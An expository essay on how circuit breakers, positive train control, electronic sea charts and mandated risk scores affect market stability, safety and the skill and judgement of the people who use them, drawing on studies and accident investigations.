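Halts should bind everyone because, as Kodres points out, when one market stops, people tend to move to another that is still open. A halt that covers only some markets may therefore just move the selling. The duty to follow collision warnings binds every crew for a similar reason. European evidence complicates this argument. In Europe, other trading venues may stay open when a share's main exchange halts it. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European markets regulator ESMA, found that trading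 on those venues largely stopped because investors waited for the main exchange to set a price.

### The four halts of March 2020

The present American breaker first stopped trading in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
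| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, examined the first halt second by second. Prices were already down more than 7% when the market opened at 9:30, but the breaker took over four minutes to trip because the index uses the previous day's price for any share that has not yet traded. Nasdaq opens its shares electronically, and all 135 of its companies in the index had traded within two seconds. Because the New York Stock Exchange opens its shares partly by hand, only 200 of its 369 had traded a second later, which delayed the automatic halt.

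Connault also looked for signs that people used the 15 minutes. He notes that long halts are for humans, since computers do not need that long to run an auction. At times during the halt, many orders disappeared at once although nothing else was happening in the market, which suggests that a person had intervened to cancel them. He could not tell how useful the pause had been to traders.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. The group included the exchanges that run the circuit breaker, so it had an interest in the answer. The SEC agreed that the halts did no apparent harm, and noted that every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But it called the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts came too soon after the opening to allow a comparison with earlier trading, and volatility normally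 declines after the opening anyway.

Other researchers have found mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile at first when trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The WFE, the exchanges' trade association, reported that selling pressure eased after the halts. These findings are compatible if the disruption was brief. It is hard to be sure the halts caused either effect, because they stopped trading in every American share at once, leaving none for comparison.

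### What happens after a halt in Europe

Guillaumie and colleagues had far more halts to study, because European exchanges halt trading in shares individually. Their sample of 10,000 shares, funds and other instruments had 8,896 halts between April and December 2016. For the main analysis, they removed halts near the opening or close and those that came in quick succession, which left 4,250. They compared the ten minutes before each halt with the ten minutes after it.

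Volatility in the halted shares was on average 1.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower after the halts. The gap between buying and selling prices was 0.79 basis points wider, which made trading slightly more expensive. In the first two minutes, the gap was 3.44 basis points wider and volatility had not yet fallen significantly. The effects were small, and the study had no control group. The unusually fast price movements that trigger halts often subside without them, so the halts may not have caused the fall in volatility.

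The study found much larger changes on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union. After a series of halts in the same share, volatility was 24 basis points lower than before the first halt, and the gap between buying and selling prices was 60 basis points narrower. Halts may help more in a real panic, but volatility can also fall more without a halt when it has risen more.

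The best sign that the pauses did some good is how much the auctions that ended them helped to set prices. For large companies, these auctions resolved about 30% of the uncertainty about the later price. Scheduled midday auctions resolved only 12%, although they usually take place in calmer conditions.

### Whether a halt attracts the selling it interrupts

A circuit breaker could make a crash worse if traders sell faster to avoid being locked in. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash by the end of the day. When the market is down 2%, the fund can sell gradually. At 6.5%, its managers know that a further fall of half a percentage point will halt trading, so they sell at once. This pushes the index closer to 7% and gives other sellers the same reason to hurry.

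Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker. In their model, investors dislike holding shares they may be unable to sell, so prices have to fall further to attract buyers, and volatility rises near the trigger. The researchers also examined trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading increased and further falls became more likely. This fits the model, but bad news also makes markets volatile while pushing them towards the trigger, so some of the pattern would probably appear without a breaker.

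China's circuit breaker took effect in January 2016. It halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days, and the index rose 2% the next day.

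China's two triggers were only two percentage points apart. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a fall to 7% would stop investors from selling until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to do it immediately. The American circuit breaker had stopped trading at almost the same levels in October 1997, and the exchanges then abandoned those levels as too low and too close together. But China's experience is weak evidence of a magnet effect, because the market was already under stress and might have fallen 7% anyway.

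Brogaard and Roshak (2016), whose study Guillaumie and colleagues summarise, had a better comparison because the SEC had introduced breakers for single shares in stages, which let them compare shares with and without one. Extreme price movements became rarer and less severe, apparently because well-informed traders held back as a price neared the trigger. This is the strongest evidence against the magnet effect, but it concerns five-minute pauses in single shares, and investors have more reason to fear losing access to the whole market for an afternoon.

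Researchers disagree about March 2020 as well. The WFE found that traders held back just before the halts, whereas Kodres thought that prices had accelerated towards the trigger. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect. It noted that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% trigger. It also noted that on the days with halts, the index kept falling after trading resumed. This second point is unconvincing, because traders could have rushed to sell before the halt even if prices fell again later. Only the halt on 18 March followed hours of normal trading, so the other three provide little evidence about how people behave as a trigger approaches.

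*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results across the literature, partly because exchanges' rules differ. The magnet effect seems most likely when a trigger is low relative to a market's usual volatility and the halt lasts for the rest of the day. There is little evidence that America's 7% trigger causes it. Nobody knows what would happen near a 20% fall, because the market has never come close to one under the current rule.

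### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has used its breaker much more often. Trading stops for 20 minutes when the main share index, the KOSPI, falls more than 8%. After a sell-off in American technology shares, this happened at 9:03 a.m. on 6 November 2026, three minutes after the market opened. It was the country's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). That count may include the smaller KOSDAQ market, where a breaker stopped trading on 15 October.

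Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that the exchange also imposed a "sidecar" about ten minutes after trading resumed. The exchange uses this milder measure when KOSPI 200 futures fall at least 5% and stay down by that much for a minute. It suspends program trading, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, for five minutes. Other trading continues, so people can still trade.

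South Korea's sidecars have not reliably stopped price falls. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 sidecars on the main market by late July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. Prices often kept falling until the full circuit breaker tripped. The exchange imposed sidecars again on two consecutive trading days in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

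These figures do not prove that the pauses failed, since prices might have fallen faster without them. They also do not prove a magnet effect, since investors had real news to react to, including doubts about spending on AI and fighting between the United States and Iran. But a trigger that trips about once a month is low for the market's current volatility, and Chen expects breakers to backfire under those conditions. The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026) reports that after a halt in July, the government planned to limit small investors' holdings of leveraged funds, a possible cause of the volatility. These funds magnify daily price movements and usually have to sell when prices fall.

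### The decline of the floor specialist

Circuit breakers stopped the whole American market on only five days between 1988 and the end of 2020, so they can hardly have deprived traders of much practice. Traders may even have learned from the halts. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt in March 2020, and the MWCB Working Group thought experience from the first three might be one reason. Another is that every share had already been trading for hours that day.

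Traders lost much more practice when computers took over ordinary trading. The New York Stock Exchange used to assign each stock to a specialist, a floor trader who ran the auction for it. Specialists also had a duty to keep trading orderly, including by buying with their own firm's money when nobody else would. They had to judge how much of a fall was due to panic, how far to let the price drop, and which brokers might have a buyer.

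A 2005 SEC regulation, Regulation NMS, made this work much less valuable. Previously, a broker generally could not buy a New York-listed share elsewhere while the floor was offering a better price. If the floor offered a share at $20.00 and an electronic market offered it at $20.01, the broker had to try the floor and wait for a person to respond. Regulation NMS protected only quotes that a computer could accept immediately. If the $20.00 offer needed a person's response, brokers could now ignore it and pay $20.01.

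The regulation did not forbid human trading, but an exchange that relied on human traders could lose orders to faster rivals. The New York Stock Exchange automated most of its trading as the new rule took effect. According to the SEC, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009. In 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who have fewer duties and no longer see orders before other traders do.

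Regulation NMS probably sped up the specialists' decline, but many would have lost their work anyway. Electronic networks already handled much of the trading in Nasdaq shares, which had never had specialists. The old rule had also protected the New York floor from faster competitors, so Regulation NMS partly removed a legal advantage that human traders had held.

### Whether markets missed the specialists

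Specialists did not prevent the 1987 crash. The presidential commission that investigated it found that some had bought heavily to counter the fall while others had not, and a firm could buy only until its money ran out. Specialists could also abuse their position, and in 2004 their firms paid more than $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of customers' orders.

The flash crash of May 2010 is the best argument for human judgement. According to the MWCB Working Group, about 14% of securities fell to at least 10% below where they had traded shortly before the crash, and some traded for one cent. Computers had matched sell orders with "stub quotes", absurdly low bids that market makers posted only to meet a duty to quote a price. A human specialist would probably not have let a large company's shares trade at a cent.

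During the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the New York Stock Exchange briefly switched from automatic trading to a slower auction when a share's price moved too fast, so that floor traders could look for buyers. But Regulation NMS did not protect these slow quotes, so orders could go to other exchanges, where few buyers were left. The floor traders could not stop prices from falling there. The SEC later banned stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes far from the market price, and introduced trading pauses that apply to every exchange at once.

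CME's computers imposed a much shorter pause, stopping trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds after a rapid fall of 5%. Prices began to rise when trading resumed. People cannot find out what is happening and agree on a price in five seconds, so if the pause caused the recovery, it probably did so mainly by giving computers time to send new orders. A halt may therefore work without human deliberation.

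The events of 24 August 2015 are harder to interpret. Prices fell sharply at the opening, though not by enough to trigger the market-wide breaker, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. Most of these funds were on an all-electronic exchange, so a lack of human market makers might have contributed. However, the New York Stock Exchange's partly manual process opened many shares late, and without current prices for those shares, traders could not work out what the funds were worth. Human involvement may have helped some shares open at sensible prices while making the funds' problems worse.

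Better evidence comes from March 2020, when the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor because of the pandemic and traded entirely by computer. *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Rösch, compares the exchange's shares with others that the closure did not affect. Trading costs and volatility rose when the floor traders left. This suggests that people were still useful in a market dominated by computers, but it does not show that earlier specialists would have stopped the crashes of 2010 or 2015.

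This evidence covers prices, trading costs and volatility, which depend on thousands of people and machines, so it doesn't measure individual competence. No study seems to have tested how well traders price shares in a simulated panic without their computers, or compared former specialists with people who learned the job after automation. The specialists clearly had fewer chances to practise, and younger traders may never have acquired the specialists' skills, but nobody has shown how much ability individual traders lost.

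## Automatic train braking and electronic sea charts

Computers took over most of the floor specialists' work. Automatic train braking still leaves the driving to a person, but limits how fast the train may go and how late the driver may brake. Electronic sea charts are closer to the specialists' case because they replaced a method of navigation that ships' officers used to practise on every watch.

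### How positive train control stops a train

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators found that the driver had been texting, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, the American rail regulator. The next month Congress passed a law requiring positive train control, which brakes a train automatically if the driver fails to.

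The law covers main lines on which the largest freight railways carry materials that are poisonous to inhale, and lines with regular intercity or commuter passenger trains. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* explains that Congress first set a deadline of 2015, then moved it to 2018, with a possible extension to 2020. All 41 railways finished in December 2020, when the system covered 57,536 route miles, according to the AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. Some railways had tested such systems before the law, but installing them everywhere the law required took twelve years, so few railways would probably have done as much voluntarily.

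The system must prevent train-to-train collisions and derailments caused by speeding. It must also keep trains out of work zones they have no permission to enter and stop them from moving through switches set the wrong way (Federal Railroad Administration, 2022).

To do this, a computer on the train compares the train's position and speed with the next speed limit or stopping point. It keeps working out how much distance the train needs to slow down. If the brakes slow the train at a constant rate, the formula is:

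distance = (v² − u²) / (2 × a)

Here v is the current speed, u is the speed the train must reach, and a is the rate at which it slows. Suppose a passenger train is travelling at 79 mph (35.3 metres per second) towards a limit of 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). If it slows by 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 1,070 metres to reach the lower speed. A computer that allows for slippery rails might use a rate of only 0.35, which gives about 1,520 metres. The driver then has to start braking 450 metres, or about 13 seconds, earlier than the train needs. Real systems also allow for factors such as the gradient and the train's weight.

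For *Technology Implications of a Cognitive Task Analysis for Locomotive Engineers*, Roth and Multer (2009) interviewed drivers and rode in cabs at seven sites between 2000 and 2005, including five where railways were testing automatic braking. The designs have changed since, but the systems still warn the driver before braking.

In one of the trial systems, a countdown appeared on the display 30 seconds before the computer would act. The train in the example would cover another 1,060 metres in that time, so its driver would see the countdown about 2.6 kilometres before the speed limit. An alarm sounded when fewer than ten seconds remained. If the driver slowed the train enough, the countdown stopped. If it reached zero, the computer applied a "penalty brake", which stopped the train. The stop caused a considerable delay, and the railway had to document the reason for it.

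### What the driver can cancel

A driver can prevent a penalty brake by slowing down in time, but cannot override the computer when they think it is wrong. Drivers in the trials wanted the authority to suppress a penalty brake that would be inappropriate or dangerous. Roth and Multer agreed that drivers should have some discretion, because designers cannot foresee every situation.

An override would also carry a risk, because drivers who often received needless penalty brakes could come to cancel them automatically. In an Italian case involving warnings, a driver passed a stop signal after pressing a button to acknowledge the warning in his cab. Most warnings on that system were needless, and drivers had learned to press the button without looking at the message. An override therefore makes more sense if the system rarely brakes without good reason, but drivers would then also need it less.

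Railways can disable the whole system during a journey, which the eCFR calls cutting it out and defines as requiring authorisation. If the system fails or someone cuts it out, the train may continue under restrictions. On track without block signals, which keep trains apart by dividing the line into sections, the eCFR usually limits the train to 40 mph. The law thus lets the driver run the train without the system, but at a lower speed.

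The Federal Railroad Administration later found gaps in these arrangements. Its *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) proposed new rules for trains that run while the system is temporarily unavailable, for example because it failed to start or the railway is doing maintenance.

### Train handling and attention

Before automatic braking, some drivers braked as late as they safely could to save time. In the trials they had to learn to brake earlier, then learned how close they could come to a penalty brake without triggering one. One driver said that if he slowed as soon as the countdown appeared and held it at 27 seconds, the train reached the new speed three quarters of a mile too early. If he held it at one or two seconds, the train was only about 500 feet short of the limit. Drivers said it could take a month or more to learn where to start braking.

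They also learned to work around the machine's weaknesses. One system read a signal only when the train reached it. If that signal warned that the next one might be red, the computer made the train stop at the next signal even if it had since turned green. Drivers therefore slowed down before the warning signal and waited for it to clear. This skill has more to do with managing the computer than with controlling a train.

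Drivers who watched the countdown closely spent less time looking at the track. One described concentrating on the display while rounding a curve where people often trespassed. The computer does not detect people on the line, so only the driver can sound the horn to warn them. Drivers told Roth and Multer that they looked at the display less after about a month, although several said that even experienced drivers could not look outside as much as they needed to. These are drivers' impressions, not measurements of where they looked. In simulator studies, however, displays that showed the speed limits and signals ahead helped drivers control their speed better and react faster.

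A driver may also come to rely on automatic warnings. In 1997 a high-speed train passed warning and stop signals at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. A known fault had disabled the device that normally warned the driver about such signals. The device could not enforce a stop, but the inquiry concluded that the loss of its warnings contributed to the accident, since drivers tend to become dependent on them.

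The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) reports a small simulator study of this problem. Three drivers completed ten sessions on 17 miles of track, some with positive train control and some without. They made three notable errors, all while the system was not in use. One was exceeding a speed limit by 40%, which the system would have prevented. The study shows that positive train control protects against ordinary lapses, but the researchers could not establish whether it also causes them because they did not test drivers who had never used it.

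The benefit of positive train control in real traffic is harder to measure than that of stability control in cars. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that the system could have prevented. About 300 people died in them, or roughly six a year, many of them in a few deadly collisions, so a few years without such a collision would prove little. Total accident figures are no better a guide, because they include accidents the system does not prevent, such as those caused by broken rails and collisions with cars at level crossings. The best evidence is still the mechanism, since a computer that enforces red signals would very probably have stopped the Chatsworth train.

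### The rule on electronic charts

An officer using a paper chart finds the ship's position at intervals and marks it in pencil. The position may come from a satellite receiver, radar, or compass bearings to two landmarks, which the officer draws as lines that cross where the ship is. An electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS) takes the position from a satellite receiver and shows it continuously on a digital chart.

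The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, made ECDIS compulsory in stages for ships on international voyages. *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, reproduces the timetable. Existing ships had until their first survey on or after 1 July of the year shown to install it.

| Type and gross tonnage | New ships built from July of | Existing ships |
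|---|---|---|
| Passenger ships, 500 and over | 2012 | 2014 |
| Tankers, 3,000 and over | 2012 | 2015 |
| Other cargo ships, 50,000 and over | 2013 | 2016 |
| Other cargo ships, 20,000 to 50,000 | 2013 | 2017 |
| Other cargo ships, 10,000 to 20,000 | 2013 | 2018 |
| Other cargo ships, 3,000 to 10,000 | 2014 | Not required |

The ECDIS rule requires shipowners to fit the equipment, but they may still navigate mainly on paper. Some chose to, while others gave up paper charts on ships that did not have to carry ECDIS. Any loss of skill with paper charts is therefore partly due to owners' choices.

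ECDIS does not steer the ship, and the officer may ignore its warnings. Its main safeguard against running aground is the safety contour, a line on the chart that separates water deep enough for the ship from water that may not be. The officer enters a depth, and the system uses the shallowest charted contour that is at least that deep. If the officer enters nothing, the system uses 30 metres. An alarm must sound if the ship is about to cross the contour.

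### The grounding of the Ovit

On 18 September 2013 the tanker Ovit, which had no paper charts, ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait. Because the ship was built in 2011, the mandate did not require it to have ECDIS until its first survey after July 2015. The accident is therefore evidence about the technology and the training, not about the effect of the law.

The planned route went straight over the bank. The third officer, on his first contract as an officer, had planned it and checked it by eye, and neither the master nor anyone else had reviewed it. The system's route check listed the risk of grounding. Investigators showed the results page to the ship's officers, who took the words "no alarms" lower down to mean that the route had no hazards, but the words referred to the data coming into the system.

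Several other safeguards had also failed:

- Under the company's formula, the depth for the safety contour was the ship's draught plus the extra amount it sinks when moving in shallow water, times 1.5. That gives (7.9 + 1) × 1.5 = 13.35 metres, for which the system would have used the 20-metre contour. The officers had left it at 30 metres, so the ship regularly crossed the line in water that was deep enough.
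- Someone had set the display never to highlight dangers ahead, which almost certainly disabled the safety contour alarm.
- The speaker did not work, because nobody had configured it correctly or someone had later changed the setting. The officers had put up with this for a long time.
- The chief officer was using a chart at a scale of 1:350,000, although the ship had one at 1:45,000. Bars across the screen warned him that details might be missing.

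The chief officer could also have looked out of the window and seen the lights marking the bank, which were visible from five nautical miles away, about 25 minutes before the ship reached it. A cadet on lookout saw flashing lights but did not report them. After the ship stopped, the chief officer thought the engines had failed, and he took 19 minutes to realise that it was aground. An unsupervised trainee at Dover Coastguard had silenced an alarm about the ship's approach. Nobody was hurt, and the ship floated off on the rising tide.

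The officers had all taken a general ECDIS course and another on the model they used. The master had been too embarrassed to ask questions in front of junior officers. An industry inspection ten days before the accident had found the passage plan well prepared.

Older methods might not have kept the Ovit from running aground. In 2006 the Lowlands Maine hit the same bank after an officer plotted its position, saw that it was back on its planned track and failed to turn. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch nevertheless counted the Ovit's grounding as the third it had investigated that was partly caused by officers' misuse of ECDIS. In one of the other two, in 2011, the audible alarm was also not working.

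### How officers use the system

The British investigators and the Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board later studied ECDIS in normal use. They interviewed 155 users and made observations on 31 ships in European waters between February and July 2018, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*.

Officers liked the continuous display of the ship's position, which reduced their workload and made it easier to understand what was happening around the ship. Nearly all masters of ships without paper charts said they would not go back to them. Some officers also thought they looked outside more because they no longer had to walk to the chart table.

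The alarms were much less popular. In narrow waters they sounded so often that crews ignored them, muted them or physically disabled the sounders, so the Ovit's silent speaker was less unusual than it might seem. Muting an alarm can be sensible when a pilot is on board and several people are watching the channel, but it is dangerous at night with one officer on the bridge, when the alarm would be most useful.

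Most users could plot and follow a route, but knew little about the safety settings or the quality of the depth data behind the chart. Some were afraid to change a setting in case they could not restore it. The more recent *From Paper to Digital*, a survey of 154 seafarers, found similar problems, with inadequate training and inconsistent use of the safety contour. Most respondents still thought ECDIS made navigation safer.

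The investigators also concluded that officers were losing the knowledge and skills they had gained from paper charts, which made them less able to take over if the system failed. Few had practised for a failure. Some ships held drills, but mostly as discussions around a table, because masters did not want to disconnect the satellite receiver. The conclusion about skills is a judgement based on interviews and observation. The investigators did not test how well officers could navigate without ECDIS or compare them with an earlier generation. For younger officers who have never worked with paper charts at sea, the problem would be never-skilling.

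### When the satellite position is wrong

Satellite signals are weak by the time they reach a ship, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing). ECDIS must sound an alarm if it loses its position, but spoofing can be more dangerous because the ship may appear in the wrong place on the chart without any alarm.

An officer can detect an error in the satellite position by comparing the chart with something that doesn't depend on satellites. On many ships, the system can lay the radar image over the chart, and if the two coastlines don't match, the position may be wrong. The officer can also take bearings to landmarks. But these checks hardly ever reveal an error in normal conditions, and some officers consider them a waste of time. The Danish Maritime Accident Investigation Board quotes a 2018 inspection of a ship that had sailed from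 Basra to Fujairah using satellite positions alone.

That route passes through the Strait of Hormuz, where interference became severe in June 2025 during the conflict between Israel and Iran. On 17 June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided nearby. Many people suspected interference, but in its first official account the United Arab Emirates blamed a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the ships. The link is more direct for the container ship MSC Antonia, which ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025. Windward, a company that tracks ships, attributed the grounding to jamming, but it relied on tracking data, which don't show what the officers saw or whether they checked their position.

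In simulator exercises, deck officers of every rank were much more likely to run aground when instructors made the satellite position fail, even though their radar still worked and the electronic chart could still estimate the ship's position from its course and speed. So having a fallback on the bridge is not enough if the officers are out of practice with it.

In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, about a decade after dropping it, partly because of fears that an enemy could disable satellite positioning. A sextant can't be jammed, but it requires a clear sky and a visible horizon, and even a skilled navigator can usually only find the ship's position to within a mile or two. That is good enough in mid-ocean, but not in a strait, where radar and bearings matter much more.

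### What each rule did for skill

American train drivers still work the throttle and brakes on every trip, so automatic braking should not weaken their manual skill much. They are more likely to forget speed limits or lose the habit of watching for signals without a reminder. Roth and Multer recommended that crews sometimes run trains with the system off to keep up this knowledge. That was easier during trials than it is now that the law requires the system. Doing it with passengers on board would also remove the protection that Congress wanted them to have, so a simulator is a better place to practice.

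The federal rules for computerised train control provide for training in how the equipment works and what to do when it fails. In the eCFR, the rule for systems that Congress did not order requires practice in manual driving only if trains run fully automatically. This limit is reasonable for braking, which drivers do all day, but the rule does little to maintain knowledge that they need only when the computer is off.

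At sea, the rule-makers paid more attention to teaching officers to use electronic charts than to maintaining their skill with paper ones, and did not do enough for either. Officers had to learn to use ECDIS, typically on a 40-hour course, and companies had to familiarise them with the equipment on their ship. The British and Danish investigators called a five-day course followed by learning on the job "far from sufficient". Most maritime colleges still taught navigation on paper, so new officers often arrived on board knowing little about ECDIS and had few chances to practise what they had learned.

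The investigators wanted colleges to teach navigation mainly on electronic charts, with a separate course for paper. This need not make officers less able to guard against a false satellite position, because they can take a bearing or a radar range and plot it on a screen instead of on paper. International standards already require officers using ECDIS to check the ship's position by independent means at appropriate intervals. But entering a bearing by hand is awkward on many systems, so officers tend not to do it.

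## Scores and recommendations that officials must consult

Some laws require public officials to consult a score calculated by a computer but leave the decision to them. Officials differ widely in how often they overrule the computer. Clerks in Polish job centres reportedly changed its result in fewer than one case in a hundred, while judges in Virginia went against a computer's recommendation in more than half of cases.

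### Poland's three profiles

A 2014 law in Poland divided unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software assigned a profile based on the answers and demographic information.

The questionnaire had 24 questions. According to the Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people*, they measured a person's distance from the labour market and readiness to enter or return to it. Each entry scored between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. The clerk had to fit what people said into fixed lists of answers, such as the list of 22 answers for the main obstacle to returning to work.

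HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that the software put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Two of the three profiles could exclude a person from some employment programmes unless the clerk intervened, according to a project summary from Poland's National Science Centre.

Clerks hardly ever changed a profile. The reported reasons were a lack of time, fear of trouble with superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. HIIG adds that the rules made changes difficult. Policy-makers had also encouraged trust in the system by presenting it as scientific and efficient, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Clerks who disagreed with a profile would have struggled to say what was wrong with it. The law did not set out the criteria, and the ministry refused several times to release them, according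 to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*. Some of the clerks' deference may have been automation bias, but those who feared trouble with a manager had a reason to accept even results they distrusted.

The low figure may also make the clerks look more passive than they were, because a clerk who wanted a particular profile could in principle have picked the answers that led to it without that counting as an override.

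Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, examined statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for a right of appeal and for rules based on law instead of internal regulations. Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to specify what personal data the system could use. Job centres stopped profiling people in 2019. The ruling concerned the system's legal basis, so it did not settle whether the clerks' power to overrule the computer had made any practical difference.

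### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest, an American judge may set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The law also recommended releasing defendants with low or moderate scores without money bail.

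*Who decides* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve questions behind the score. A defendant with another case pending gets 7 points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions add 2, having no verified local address for the past year adds 2, and having no verified means of support adds 1. The total of 12 is a moderate score, so the law recommends release without payment. A history of drug or alcohol abuse would raise the total to 14, a high score, for which the law makes no recommendation.

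A court officer told the judge the risk level by phone, usually without the defendant present, and the judge decided within a few minutes. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough, according to the economist Alex Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024). About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The cut-off was therefore a policy choice to release more people, which the prediction did not require.

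In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson, a law professor, compared the trend in releases before and after the law. The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016, according to The Intercept (2020), a news site. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that total releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. They actually rose by 4 points, probably less than the rise in releases without bail because some of the defendants whom judges excused from bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

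Other changes over the same period could also have affected bail decisions, so Albright used high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as a control group. The data covered about 131,000 bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Release without money bail became about 50% more common for defendants with low and moderate scores, with no similar rise for those with high scores. Part of this increase came from judges who had not looked at the risk level until the law required it. In the revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. With the effect of its new use in the other cases removed, the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30% to 40% more common among defendants close to the cut-off.

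The two studies are compatible because Albright's data end before most of the fading that Stevenson observed. Kentucky stopped using this version of the score in July 2013, which makes data from later years harder to interpret.

### How a recommendation shifts the blame

Most judges already knew the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that it changed how much blame they expected. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

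In Albright's model, a judge compares two expected costs:

cost of money bail = chance of detention × cost of detention

cost of release = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose that money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge counts detention as a loss of 1 and blame for misconduct as a loss of 4. The expected loss from money bail is 0.5. If the chance of misconduct after release is 20%, the expected loss from release is 0.8, so the judge sets money bail. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature. If this cuts the judge's loss from blame to 2, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and the judge releases the defendant, although the predicted risk is still 20%.

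The results fit this model, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that judges thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Either way, the effect of a duty to consult depends heavily on whether the official receives only a prediction or also a recommended action.

Defendants did not benefit equally. The Intercept reported a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Albright's 2024 version found that Black defendants gained less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. A statewide average can hide such differences in how judges respond to the same advice.

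### Virginia's sentencing tool

Virginia abolished parole in the 1990s and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it planned to divert a quarter of its nonviolent offenders to probation or other milder punishments, and in July 2002 it introduced a statewide risk score to select them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied the effects.

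The score covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for factors such as age, employment and earlier convictions. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier stays in prison or jail add only 9. If the total falls below a cut-off, the officer ticks a box on the cover sheet that recommends an alternative punishment.

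Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were otherwise very similar. Those who received the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool influenced sentences, but only 44% of the defendants recommended for diversion received it. Prosecutors are partly responsible for this, because most cases end in a guilty plea, often with a negotiated sentence.

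The duty to consult was only partly effective. About 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible had a score, though the researchers' definition of eligibility was slightly too broad. Only half of the judges surveyed said that they always or almost always considered the result, and one judge, speaking to researchers, compared using it to going to psychics.

Judges were especially lenient to the young. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence. The tool still raised young people's chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but in a simulation where judges always complied, the increase was 15 points. This leniency was probably deliberate, since courts have long treated young offenders as less to blame. A score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame, so a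 judge can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation.

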